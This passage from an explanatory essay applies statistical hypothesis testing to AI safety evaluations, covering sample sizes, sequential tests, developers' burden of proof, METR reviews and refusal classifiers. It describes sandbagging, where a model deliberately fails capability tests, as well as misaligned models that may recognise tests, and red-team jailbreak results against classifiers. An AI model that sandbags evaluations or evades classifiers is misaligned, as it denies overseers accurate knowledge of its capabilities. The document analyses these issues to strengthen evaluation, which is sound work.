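These suites do worse at comparing two models. Suppose the old model's harm rate is 1 percent and the new model's is half that. Kaur simulated tests of "no difference" at an alpha of 5 percent and found that their power ranges from 15 percent with the smallest suite to 59 percent with the largest. Reaching 80 percent power would take about 3,679 prompts per model. When the old model's rate is 8 percent, half of the suites have adequate power.

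The calculations use only the size of each suite and an assumed harm rate, so they don't rank the suites by quality. Two of the eight suites don't measure harmful answers in the usual way. XSTest checks whether models wrongly refuse safe requests, and SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test. Kaur includes both because developers cite all eight to support similar claims about release.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi find the same weakness in capability evaluations. They applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations reporting the absence of a capability were underpowered at the thresholds their policy claims imply. Under the unsafe null, such an evaluation had little chance of clearing even a harmless model. Reporting "no capability found" on the basis of one relies on the safe null, whether or not the evaluators chose a null.

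### Correlated prompts and the unit of a trial

All these sample sizes assume independent trials, but results within a family of prompts built from one template are correlated. Kaur adjusts for this with a standard correction from survey sampling, which divides the number of prompts by

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the average size of a family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so 1,000 prompts carry about as much information as 294 independent ones.

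Kaur warns that this correction is only approximate when the evaluator wants the probability of a clean run, and recommends a beta-binomial model, in which the success rate varies between families. Under this model, an AI model with an average success rate of 1 percent would have a 23 percent chance of passing a suite of 12 families with 25 prompts each and a within-family correlation of 0.1. With 300 independent prompts, the chance would be 5 percent. Reducing it to 5 percent with correlated prompts would take 25 families, or 625 prompts.

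The evaluator also has to decide what counts as one trial. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, a language model that Anthropic released in 2023. Anthropic tested 328 prompts and reported that four of them produced a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. That puts the rate per prompt between 0.33 and 3.09 percent with 95 percent confidence. Users receive individual responses, but readers can't calculate the rate per response from these figures, because Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and reported only the number of prompts that produced a more harmful one.

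Independence is not enough if the test tasks differ from real use. Kaur compared two suites of adversarial prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that prompts within a suite resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. This comparison covers only ordinary use, and the suites may be closer to what real attackers write. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (ICML 2026), Wu, Sima and Szpankowski study when tests on some tasks can support a guarantee about a whole family of tasks. In one of their two settings, the required number of samples depends on how much the test environments differ from one another.

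### Stopping a test early

An evaluator who sees one success in 299 trials may want to run 174 more and switch to the plan that allows one success in 473. For a model whose true success rate is exactly 1 percent, this raises the chance of wrongly clearing it from 5 percent to 7.6 percent, because the model gets a second chance to pass. Repeated checking raises the error rate further. The p-value of a result is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that a tester who recalculates the p-value after every observation and may continue indefinitely is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

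Stopping early is harmless once the remaining trials cannot change the verdict. If the plan allows no successes, the evaluator can stop at the first one, which takes about 20 trials on average if the model's true success rate is 5 percent. *Early Detection of Treatments Side Effect* (2024) proves that stopping this way leaves the power unchanged in a similar test, which monitors vaccinated people for a side effect.

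The evaluator can use a sequential probability ratio test to clear a model early. Suppose the danger threshold is a success rate of 1 percent and the evaluator wants to clear models with a rate of 0.1 percent. The likelihood ratio of these two rates starts at 1. Each failed attempt multiplies it by 0.990/0.999, or about 0.991, and each success multiplies it by 10. The evaluator clears the model if the ratio falls to 1/20, and stops without clearing it if the ratio rises to 20. A model at 1 percent has at most a 5 percent chance of passing, and a model at 0.1 percent has at least a 95 percent chance.

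A run with no successes reaches the lower limit after 332 trials, and one success delays that by about 255 trials. Testing a model with a true success rate of 0.1 percent takes about 420 trials on average, whereas the smallest fixed plan that meets both error limits takes 628. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive a test of this type that takes up to 40 percent fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

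Newer methods, which use e-values, allow even more freedom over when to stop. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, explains an e-value as the winnings of a gambler who bets against the null hypothesis in a game that is fair if the null hypothesis is true. A gambler who starts a fair game with one dollar and cannot go into debt has at most a 5 percent chance of ever holding 20 dollars. A tester who rejects the null hypothesis when the gambler holds 20 dollars therefore keeps alpha at 5 percent no matter when the test ends.

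A confidence sequence applies the same idea to intervals. It gives an interval after each question, with at least a 95 percent chance that all the intervals contain the model's true average score. An evaluator can therefore stop as soon as an interval's upper end drops below the danger threshold, whereas an ordinary 95 percent interval is guaranteed only if the number of questions is chosen in advance. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses a confidence sequence to estimate a model's average score on a fixed set of questions. It also uses earlier models' records to choose informative questions, but on some data sets choosing questions at random worked better.

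Zhou and colleagues test two opposing null hypotheses side by side. The "model's null" is that the system performs adequately on every sizeable group of inputs, which is a safe null. The "auditor's null" is that the auditor will eventually find a group on which the system performs badly. The audit ends when the evidence is strong enough to reject either null, and if neither is rejected, the result is inconclusive. The two tests need no correction for multiple testing, because at most one of the nulls can be true.

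Both can be false, however. In simulations with a weakness planted in the system, auditors who followed a plan fixed in advance often failed to find it, and their tests rejected the auditor's null. Rejecting it was correct, since those searches would have found nothing, but a reader could easily take the result to mean that the system had no weakness.

### Testing several capabilities

Developers usually test a model for several dangerous capabilities, and the choice of null hypothesis determines whether they need to correct for the number of tests. Suppose the evaluator will clear a model only if it lacks all ten capabilities tested. Under the unsafe null, the evaluator must reject all ten null hypotheses. If the model has one of the capabilities, the evaluator can clear it only by wrongly rejecting that null hypothesis, which happens with probability at most alpha. The other nine tests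 can only make a wrong clearance less likely, so the evaluator can run each test at the 5 percent level without a correction, even if the results are correlated.

Statisticians call this an intersection-union test. Rubin (2026), in *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach*, notes that testers may raise alpha on the individual tests to compensate for the procedure's low power. *Power Under Multiplicity Project (PUMP)* (2021) gives an example of how strict the procedure is. If two null hypotheses are both true and the tests are independent, the chance of wrongly rejecting both is alpha squared, or 0.25 percent when alpha is 5 percent.

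A safe model is more likely to fail when it must pass several tests. A model with a true success rate of 0.1 percent has a 74 percent chance of passing one test that requires 299 trials with no successes, but only about a 5 percent chance of passing ten such independent tests. Using 628 trials per capability and allowing up to two successes in each test raises its chance of passing all ten to 77 percent.

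The situation reverses under the safe null, where the evaluator flags the model if any one of the ten tests rejects. Each test then adds a chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent and each has a 5 percent Type I error rate, an incapable model has about a 40 percent chance of being flagged (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) makes the same calculation for drugs that need to succeed on only one of several measures. With a 2.5 percent chance of a false success on each measure, the overall chance is about 7 percent for three measures and 22 percent for ten.

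The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides alpha by the number of tests. With ten capabilities and 100 trials for each, the evaluator would need five successes on a capability, instead of four, to flag the model for it. If the model's true success rate on one capability is 5 percent, the chance of flagging it for that capability falls from 74 to 56 percent. Under the safe null, a developer who tests more capabilities and corrects for them therefore makes each dangerous capability harder to detect.

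Bukkapatnam and Karuturi propose the Bonferroni correction and a related one, named after the statistician R. J. Simes, for evaluating several capabilities at once. A correction makes sense if the evaluator wants to publish a separate finding on each capability and keep the chance of even one false "absent" below 5 percent. It is unnecessary for a single decision to clear the whole model, and it adds many trials. With ten capabilities and a threshold of 1 percent, Bonferroni raises the number of clean trials needed for each capability from 299 to 528. The basic Simes test evaluates the claim that all the null hypotheses are true. Rejecting that claim under the unsafe null would show only that the model lacks at least one of the ten capabilities, which is not enough to clear it.

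Philosophers of statistics disagree about selective reporting. Suppose a developer tests 20 capabilities, the model is exactly at the threshold on each, and the developer announces only those it appears to lack. If the tests are independent and each has an alpha of 5 percent, the chance of at least one false announcement is 64 percent. As Rubin describes Mayo's view, 64 percent is the relevant error rate because the search through 20 tests was part of the procedure. Rubin replies that a claim about one named capability still has an error rate of 5 percent, though hiding the other results may mislead readers in other ways. The dispute matters less if the developer must show that all 20 capabilities are absent before releasing the model, because then it gains nothing by leaving out a failed test.

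### Elicitation and positive controls

The tests described so far put an upper limit on the success rate achieved with the evaluator's own prompts and tools. Rubin stresses that a Type I error rate covers only random sampling error, not systematic errors such as unsuitable testing conditions. If users with better tools would succeed at ten times the evaluator's rate, 299 clean trials place their success rate below about 10 percent, not 1 percent. An evaluator who knew the factor was ten could lower the threshold to 0.1 percent and run 2,995 trials, but evaluators rarely know the factor.

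Weak elicitation has the same effect as an insensitive drug trial. When the null hypothesis is that a model is unsafe, a model with the dangerous capability may pass far more than 5 percent of the time, even though the evaluator has calculated everything correctly.

In practice, the main obstacle to proving that a capability is absent is that evaluations cannot establish upper bounds on capabilities. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) lists this among the basic limits of evaluation. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), current tests still cannot rule out a given harmful capability. It adds that the worst behaviour found in an assessment is only a lower bound on the worst possible, so most evaluations tend to underestimate the risk.

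Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* argues that an upper bound is credible only if the evaluators have at least as much skill and labour as the people who might misuse the model. For example, a team of 100 full-time contractors would probably outmatch any lone terrorist. The bound holds only for the tools available at the time, so the developer has to repeat the evaluation as methods improve. This works only while the developer controls the model, because a developer that has published the weights can't withdraw the model if a later result is worrying.

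Evaluators can check their procedure with a positive control, a reference model that they know has the capability. If the procedure fails to bring out the capability in the reference model, its failure on a new model is not evidence that the capability is absent. Kaur finds that laboratories routinely build such reference models but almost never report how often their procedure succeeds on them.

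Suppose the procedure is a campaign in which experts spend a week trying to get the model to perform the task, and 18 of 20 independent campaigns succeed on the reference model. If the true success rate is 90 percent, two campaigns on a capable model would both fail only 1 percent of the time. But 20 campaigns are a small sample, and the 95 percent lower bound on the success rate is 72 percent. At that rate, both would fail 8 percent of the time, so the evaluator needs three campaigns to get below 5 percent. Kaur warns against counting the hundreds of prompts within a campaign as separate trials, because the experts choose each one based on the previous answers.

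The evaluator also needs to know how often the procedure yields an apparent success on a model that lacks the capability, for instance because a grader accepts a plausible but useless answer. Kaur compares two procedures that both succeed on 90 percent of dangerous models. If one also "succeeds" on 10 percent of acceptable models, a single failed campaign is nine times as probable from an acceptable model as from a dangerous one. If the other "succeeds" on 85 percent of acceptable models, a failed campaign is only 1.5 times as probable. (Kaur chose these rates for illustration, and also derives how strong the evidence should be from the costs of the two errors.)

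Relying on a positive control means assuming that the new model will respond to the procedure much as the reference model did. That assumption fails if the new model sandbags, meaning it deliberately underperforms. A model that can do the task but always fails it in tests will produce a clean run with probability 1, just like a model that cannot do it. The likelihood ratio of a clean run is therefore 1, whether the run has 299 trials or 300,000. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) reaches the same conclusion by a formal argument. Behavioural tests set a lower bound on what a model can do, but they set an upper bound only if the model cooperates, so a developer who relies on them alone to claim that a capability is absent is assuming cooperation.

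Evidence for that assumption has to come from something other than the count of successes and failures. Redwood Research suggests checking whether the model's results fit the pattern of earlier models and related tasks, or training the model directly on the dangerous task to penalise underperforming. Training helps only if the model also holds back during training and the training signal can detect this, which is harder when the model is better at the task than the people who grade it.

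## Who must supply the evidence when capability tests are inconclusive

When capability tests reject neither null hypothesis, the developer still has to decide whether to release the model, and the choice of null determines the default. If the null is that the model is safe, the developer releases it unless the tests show that it is dangerous, so anyone who wants to hold it back must supply the missing evidence. If the null is that the model is unsafe, the developer restricts it unless the tests show that it is harmless, so the developer must supply the evidence.

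AI companies long followed the first rule without stating it. In early 2025, Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* cited Lawrence Chan of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, as saying that companies implicitly relied on low test scores as evidence that their models were safe. This was reasonable while scores were low, because a model that fails a biology quiz is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon. A high score is much weaker evidence of danger, since building a weapon is far harder than passing a quiz. Once models began to pass, the tests no longer supported a conclusion of either safety or danger, so the choice of default began to matter.

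### What triggers safeguards

The largest developers publish frameworks that link dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, the company could release a model with ordinary safeguards if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from its danger thresholds. A model past a threshold needed the stricter AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards, which include classifiers that block dangerous requests and tighter security for the model's weights. The policy therefore used an unsafe null, because Anthropic had to show that a model was well below the threshold before it could skip the ASL-3 safeguards.

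The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* instead required OpenAI to put safeguards in place before releasing a model that reached "High" capability, such as the ability to give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. Read literally, this is a safe null, because the duty begins when the model has the capability, not when OpenAI fails to rule it out. However, an internal advisory group judged the evidence and could recommend safeguards sooner.

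In the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, Google DeepMind tested models against an "alert threshold" set low enough to give a warning before a model became dangerous. The null hypothesis is still that the model is safe, but the tester needs less evidence to reject it. Lowering the threshold reduces misses when the tests are sensitive, but it does little if the tests are too few or too weak to produce a warning, because the model then passes by default.

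### "Cannot rule out" decisions in 2025

Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, the company said it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons but could no longer clearly rule it out. In one trial, participants drafting plans to acquire a biological weapon scored 63 percent on average with Opus 4 and 25 percent with only the internet. Anthropic judged this 2.5-fold improvement too close to its danger level to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. It did rule out the need for ASL-3 for Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day.

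OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, an assistant that can operate a web browser and other software for its user. The company had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which was its own definition of High capability. It treated the agent as High anyway and turned on the matching safeguards. OpenAI acted as if the null hypothesis were that the agent was unsafe, although its framework called for safeguards when a model reached the capability. Such a precaution depends on the company's judgement at each release, while Anthropic's rule put the burden of proof on the company in advance.

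In both cases, the developer could not reject the null hypothesis that the model was unsafe. This cost the developer some money and caused some false alarms for its users, but it did not stop the release.

### Changes in 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI extended its precaution to a second risk area, cybersecurity. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High capability in that area because it could not rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

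Anthropic had more trouble with its AI R&D-4 threshold, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Crossing it would have obliged the company to write an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risks from a model pursuing goals of its own. In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that ruling out this ability was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It still published a report on the model's sabotage risk, as it had promised to do for every model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

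Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets out what a developer should be able to argue about each danger. For example, once AI systems could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, the developer should make a "strong argument" that they will not. At first the argument can be simple and rest mainly on what the systems cannot do. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the argument should also draw on monitoring, restrictions on what the systems can access, and evidence that they are not inclined to deceive.

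The developer bears the burden of proof here, and plausibility alone triggers it. The trigger for automated research is stricter, because Anthropic must determine either that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or that AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation. An inconclusive test would not meet the first condition, so for this danger the wording is closer to a null hypothesis that the model is safe.

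According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The strong arguments in the new policy, version 3.4, are recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to following alone. Its own commitments include keeping safeguards against chemical and biological misuse at least as strong as ASL-3 and publishing regular Risk Reports.

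*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a dispute over Anthropic's promise to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, objects that it abandoned the promise. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility. In statistical terms, Anthropic still treats "the model is unsafe" as the null hypothesis that its arguments must reject, but it no longer promises to slow down or stop if they fail to.

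### Believing that risk is low and ruling out that it is high

METR's reviews of Anthropic's models show how much these two judgements can differ. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find an upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR could not establish a limit. METR still thought Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It based this partly on the trend across earlier models, additional information from Anthropic, and mistakes it had seen the model make.

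Anthropic's second Risk Report followed in August. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that the company raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models, meaning models with harmful goals of their own, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues from a chain of probability judgements. For example, Anthropic considers it "unlikely" that its models have strong hidden capabilities and "very unlikely" that they have a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

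Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities and not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if it existed.

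These positions are consistent. After 100 trials without a success, an evaluator may reasonably believe that a model's success rate is below 1 percent, especially if similar models have also failed, although the trials alone cannot show it. That belief can draw on background knowledge, but rejecting the unsafe null requires results that a dangerous model would rarely produce. The doubt about Anthropic's methods is the same one Mayo raised about the formaldehyde studies. The agreement rests on limited capabilities, so it may not hold for the next model.

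A second METR review shows that the default can decide the outcome. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, this time for the models Anthropic had on July 15, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That finding would trigger safeguards under a rule that requires them unless the company can exclude a crossing, but not under a rule that waits until the company determines that a crossing has happened.

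The developer also controls most of the evidence. The October reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication, though it removed nothing. METR saw much more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors.

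In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside checking cannot achieve much yet because companies' claims about risk are too imprecise to verify or disprove. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, wants companies and independent investigators to produce and publish far more evidence first, so that outside scientists could judge it. These scientists would weigh the evidence differently from company staff, since they would suffer from a catastrophe but gain less from moving fast.

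### Drugs and toxic chemicals

Congress changed the default for new drugs in the United States in 1962. Before then, an application to sell a new drug took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA intervened. Since then, the manufacturer has had to supply substantial evidence from well-controlled studies that the drug works, and the FDA has had to approve it before sale. The null hypothesis is that the drug has no benefit. If a trial is too small to tell whether the drug works, the drug stays off the market, just as it would if the trial had found no benefit.

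The textbook convention of starting from "no effect" protects patients when the question is whether a drug works, but it protects the manufacturer when the question is whether a chemical is toxic. The environmental economist Talbot Page criticised it for this in 1978. As Adelman explains in *Harmonizing Methods of Scientific Inference With the Precautionary Principle* (2004), Page argued that wrongly judging a catastrophic chemical to be benign does far more harm than wrongly judging a benign one to be catastrophic, because the second mistake only loses the chemical's modest benefits. Yet standard tests set a fixed limit on the rate of the second mistake and leave those who want regulation to prove harm.

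Adelman's article also shows how easily the labels can be swapped. In the quotation from Page, a bracketed note uses "Type I error" for wrongly judging a chemical benign. Two sentences later, Adelman writes that standard methods concentrate on Type I errors, now meaning overregulation. The first use is correct if the null hypothesis is that the chemical is dangerous, and the second is correct if the null hypothesis is that the chemical is safe.

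Adelman replies to Page that the bias comes from how people use the tests, not from the statistics. Statistical theory does not require a null hypothesis of "no harm", and equivalence tests already reverse it. Another reply is that overregulation sometimes does more total harm than underregulation, for instance when a ban removes a useful product that has no good substitute. Adelman accepts that such cases exist, but thinks it is enough for Page's argument that underregulation sometimes clearly does more harm. Defenders of precaution add that, in fairness, a company that profits from a chemical should bear the burden of uncertainty before its potential victims do.

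US law later moved somewhat closer to Page's position. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a company could start making a new chemical 90 days after notifying the EPA unless the agency acted. Since 2016, the EPA has had to make a finding on the chemical's risk before production can start.

### What the developer stands to gain

Page's argument depends on how bad each mistake is. The economist Aleksey Tetenov made a separate argument for the unsafe null in *An Economic Theory of Statistical Testing* (2016), based on who decides to take the test. His main example was drug approval.

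A company knows more than the regulator about whether its product is any good. It can pay a cost C for a trial, and if the product passes, approval is worth G to the company. The regulator's null hypothesis is that the product is bad, so a bad product passes with probability at most alpha. A company that knows its product is bad can therefore expect to make at most

alpha × G − C

by applying. This is zero or less when alpha is no higher than C/G. The regulator can then keep such companies from applying at all, without knowing the base rate of bad products.

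Suppose a trial costs $10 million and approval is worth $100 million. At an alpha of 5 percent, a company with a worthless drug would lose $5 million on average by applying, so it would not apply. If approval is worth $1 billion, the same company would gain $40 million on average, and the regulator would need to lower alpha to 1 percent to deter it. Repeating the trial doesn't help the company, because each attempt costs another $10 million and has no better odds. Tetenov calculates that an alpha of about 15 percent would be low enough to deter companies with worthless drugs from an average late-stage trial.

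In the model, a regulator might limit only the Type I error rate and leave power to the applicant, because a company with a good drug has an incentive to run a trial large enough to show that the drug works. Setting alpha below C/G would deter some of these companies without deterring any more companies with bad drugs.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) extends this from a yes-or-no decision to permissions that grow with the evidence. A regulator might let a company sell a limited quantity after a modest result and more after a stronger one. To deter companies with bad products, the regulator must ensure that the permission a bad product earns is worth no more, on average, than the cost of the trial. The value of the permission divided by that cost is an e-value, which can be understood as a gambler's winnings from betting against the null hypothesis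 in a fair game.

For an AI developer, release may be worth far more than testing costs. If tests cost $1 million and release is worth $1 billion, Tetenov's rule gives an alpha of 0.1 percent. At a danger threshold of 1 percent, the developer would then need 688 clean trials, instead of the 299 needed at an alpha of 5 percent. If release is worth $10 billion, it would need 917. A much stricter alpha thus requires only a few times as many trials. However, a model with a true success rate of 0.1 percent, well below the danger threshold, would pass the 688-trial test only about half the time.

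The theory fits AI imperfectly. It explains how to deter companies that know their product is bad, but a developer may not know whether its model is dangerous. In METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, staff of both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of the confidential evidence. A developer in doubt may still apply, and alpha then limits how often a dangerous model passes but not how often one is submitted. In addition, the cost C includes only what the company would save by not applying. If the company would run the same tests anyway, C is close to zero and no practical alpha deters it, unless it also faces a fee or liability for later harm.

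### How much testing each null encourages

The choice of null also affects how thoroughly a developer wants to test. The table uses a danger threshold of 1 percent and an alpha of 5 percent. The dangerous model succeeds in 3 percent of attempts and the harmless one in 0.1 percent.

| Trials | Chance that the dangerous model passes under the safe null | Chance that the harmless model passes under the unsafe null |
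|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 0% |
| 100 | 65% | 0% |
| 299 | 21% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 99.6% |

Under the safe null, a developer that wants to release the dangerous model does best to run ten trials and stop. A developer with the harmless model has no reason to run more either, because its model passes almost every time however many it runs, and more testing can only cost money or delay the release. Under the unsafe null, ten trials help neither developer. The developer of the harmless model gains by running 1,000, but the developer of the dangerous model gains nothing from more trials, since its model has almost no chance of passing with 299 and even less with 1,000.

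A null hypothesis that the model is unsafe encourages developers to run more trials but not better ones, because a developer that wants to pass still benefits from eliciting the model's capabilities poorly. To remove this advantage, a regulator could require a positive control to show that the tests can detect a capability when it is present, or have someone who gains nothing from the release run the tests.

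### When the unsafe null cannot be rejected

Critics of precaution can object that making "the model is unsafe" the null hypothesis may amount to a ban. If the danger threshold is one success in a million attempts, the developer needs about 3 million trials without a success. If the model may be sandbagging, no number of such trials is enough. METR could not find an upper limit for Mythos 5, so a rule that required one from capability tests alone would have kept the model off the market, although METR thought the model probably lacked the ability in question.

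How serious this is depends on what happens when a developer cannot reject the unsafe null. Anthropic released Opus 4 and OpenAI released ChatGPT agent with extra safeguards, so the unsafe null added requirements for release but did not prevent it. The developer then needs evidence that the safeguards work, which it can get even if it cannot show that a capability is absent. But it still has the burden of proof, and if it cannot show that the safeguards are adequate, it faces the same choice again. Anthropic's original answer was to pause.

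A regulator can check in advance whether a rule amounts to a ban by asking which results would satisfy it. If no feasible result would, the regulator should argue for the ban directly or accept other kinds of evidence. Adelman describes some versions of the precautionary principle as favouring a ban when the potential harm is great, the uncertainty is large and cheap alternatives exist, and lighter regulation when the opposite holds. A frontier AI model may well meet the first two conditions, but it is doubtful that cheap alternatives exist.

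Anthropic also argues against a ban that one company imposes on itself. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its chance to do safety research at the frontier. This argument applies to voluntary commitments but is much weaker against a default that binds every developer. Anthropic concludes that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue for the safety of their systems, and which of those arguments are adequate.

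## Refusal classifiers and the limit on wrongly refused requests

When Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 was dangerous, it released the model with classifiers that block dangerous requests. A developer that relies on such classifiers has to choose a null hypothesis again, this time for individual requests. It can answer requests unless there is strong evidence that they are harmful, or block them unless there is strong evidence that they are harmless.

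A refusal classifier can score the user's request, the model's answer, or both together. If the score is below the threshold, the user gets the model's answer. Otherwise, the developer's software refuses, sends the exchange to a second classifier, or passes the request to a weaker model. Some classifiers also score the answer as the model writes it, so the software can stop the answer partway.

### Limiting refusals first

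In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. They set the thresholds of their first prototype for maximum resistance to misuse. In an estimated 3,000 hours or more of attempts, no outside tester got it to give detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions about weapons. But it refused about 44 percent of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it impractical.

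For an improved version of the classifiers, limited to chemical weapons, the researchers tried many pairs of thresholds, one for requests and one for answers, and kept the pair that caught the most harmful attempts within fixed limits on false alarms. In real conversations of several turns, for instance, the classifiers could raise the false-alarm rate by at most 0.5 percentage points. This is Neyman's rule with "safe" as the null hypothesis, because the fixed limit applies to false alarms. In an automated test, the guarded model refused more than 95 percent of harmful attempts, compared with 14 percent for the same model without classifiers. On a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the classifiers added 0.38 percentage points to the refusal rate, or 19 conversations.

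The rate behind this average varies widely between users. The classifiers wrongly flagged 1.50 percent of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, but 26.05 percent of the graduate-level ones in GPQA. An overall limit does little to protect a small group. If one request in 1,000 were a graduate-level chemistry question, refusing 26 percent of those questions would add less than 0.03 percentage points to the overall refusal rate. The developer could refuse all of them and still meet a limit of 0.5 points. Protecting chemists would require a separate limit for chemistry. Sharma and colleagues also found that larger classifiers generally flagged fewer of these questions wrongly at the same level of robustness, so part of the problem is that small classifiers are poor at interpreting difficult chemistry.

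*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a two-stage system. A probe scores every exchange using the model's internal activations, and about 5.5 percent of traffic is escalated to a larger classifier. The system then combines the two scores and compares the result with a threshold. In a month of real traffic, it flagged 0.05 percent of requests as ones to refuse, so fewer than one in 100 of the escalated exchanges would have been refused.

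In an earlier version of this design, the developers set the first stage's threshold to limit misses and the second stage's to limit false alarms. The first stage flagged the vast majority of known harmful examples, while the second flagged only 0.1 percent of a collection of real conversations. A false alarm at the first stage uses some computing time but does not affect the user, so the developers could accept many more there.

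Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the change from 0.38 to 0.05 percent as an 87 percent drop in refusals. This overstates the improvement, because the older figure is for conversations and the newer one is for individual requests, and a conversation usually contains several requests. The 2026 researchers measured a refusal rate of 0.073 percent for a previous-generation system on production traffic, so the new system reduced refusals by about a third. Anthropic also describes the 0.05 percent as a rate for harmless requests, although the paper gives it for all traffic. This matters little, because harmful requests are so rare that the false-alarm rate cannot be much higher than the overall refusal rate.

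The evidence on misses is weaker. Testers spent about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on the 2026 system and found one serious vulnerability, a method that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. For the previous generation, testers had found 13 in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 on average, but one or none about 12 percent of the time. The new system is probably more robust, but a test at an alpha of 5 percent would not reject the hypothesis of no difference. This calculation also treats attempts as independent, but testers learn from each one.

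### Rates per request and per session

A small error rate per request can add up to a large one for a regular user. If each harmless request has a 0.05 percent chance of refusal and the requests are independent, the chance of at least one refusal in 100 requests is

1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 4.9 percent

A per-session figure therefore means little without the number of requests per session. If 5 percent of sessions contain a refusal, the rate per request is about 0.05 percent when sessions have 100 requests and about 0.5 percent when they have ten.

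Real refusals are not independent, because they depend on what the user works on. A novelist may never see one, while a toxicologist may see several a day. For a given refusal rate per request, this clustering lowers the share of sessions with at least one refusal but concentrates the refusals on fewer people.

The same accumulation happens within a single answer. A classifier that scores an answer after every word or so has many chances to produce a score above the threshold, and one is enough to stop the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* averages its probe's scores over 16 consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) during training, so that one stray high score does not stop a harmless answer.

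Misses also add up when a user keeps trying. If a classifier misses 5 percent of harmful attempts and the attempts are independent, a user has a better than even chance of getting at least one through in 14 attempts and a 95 percent chance in 59. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every way round its safeguards. It aims to make the remaining ones take enough time and effort that it can detect and stop them before anyone uses them at scale.

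A single miss may also be of little use to someone who needs many correct answers. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a model of a 50-step scientific process in which every step must succeed. They assume that each step has a 95 percent chance of success with full help from an AI and 50 percent with partial help. If the safeguards reduce help from full to partial on 40 percent of the steps, the chance of completing the process falls by a factor of roughly 100,000. They present the model only as an illustration, since it assumes that the steps are independent and that a user cannot recover from an error by asking again.

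### Guaranteeing the limit on false alarms

The thresholds in both sets of experiments met their limits on the data used to choose them. Tong and colleagues showed in simulations that a threshold chosen this way exceeds the limit on new data about half the time. Their Neyman-Pearson classification algorithm adds a safety margin and works with any classifier that produces a score.

The developer picks two numbers. Alpha is the limit on the false-alarm rate, and delta is the acceptable probability that the true rate will exceed that limit. The developer then sets aside n harmless requests that played no part in training, scores them, and sorts the scores from lowest to highest. If the threshold is the k-th lowest score, the probability that the true false-alarm rate exceeds alpha is at most

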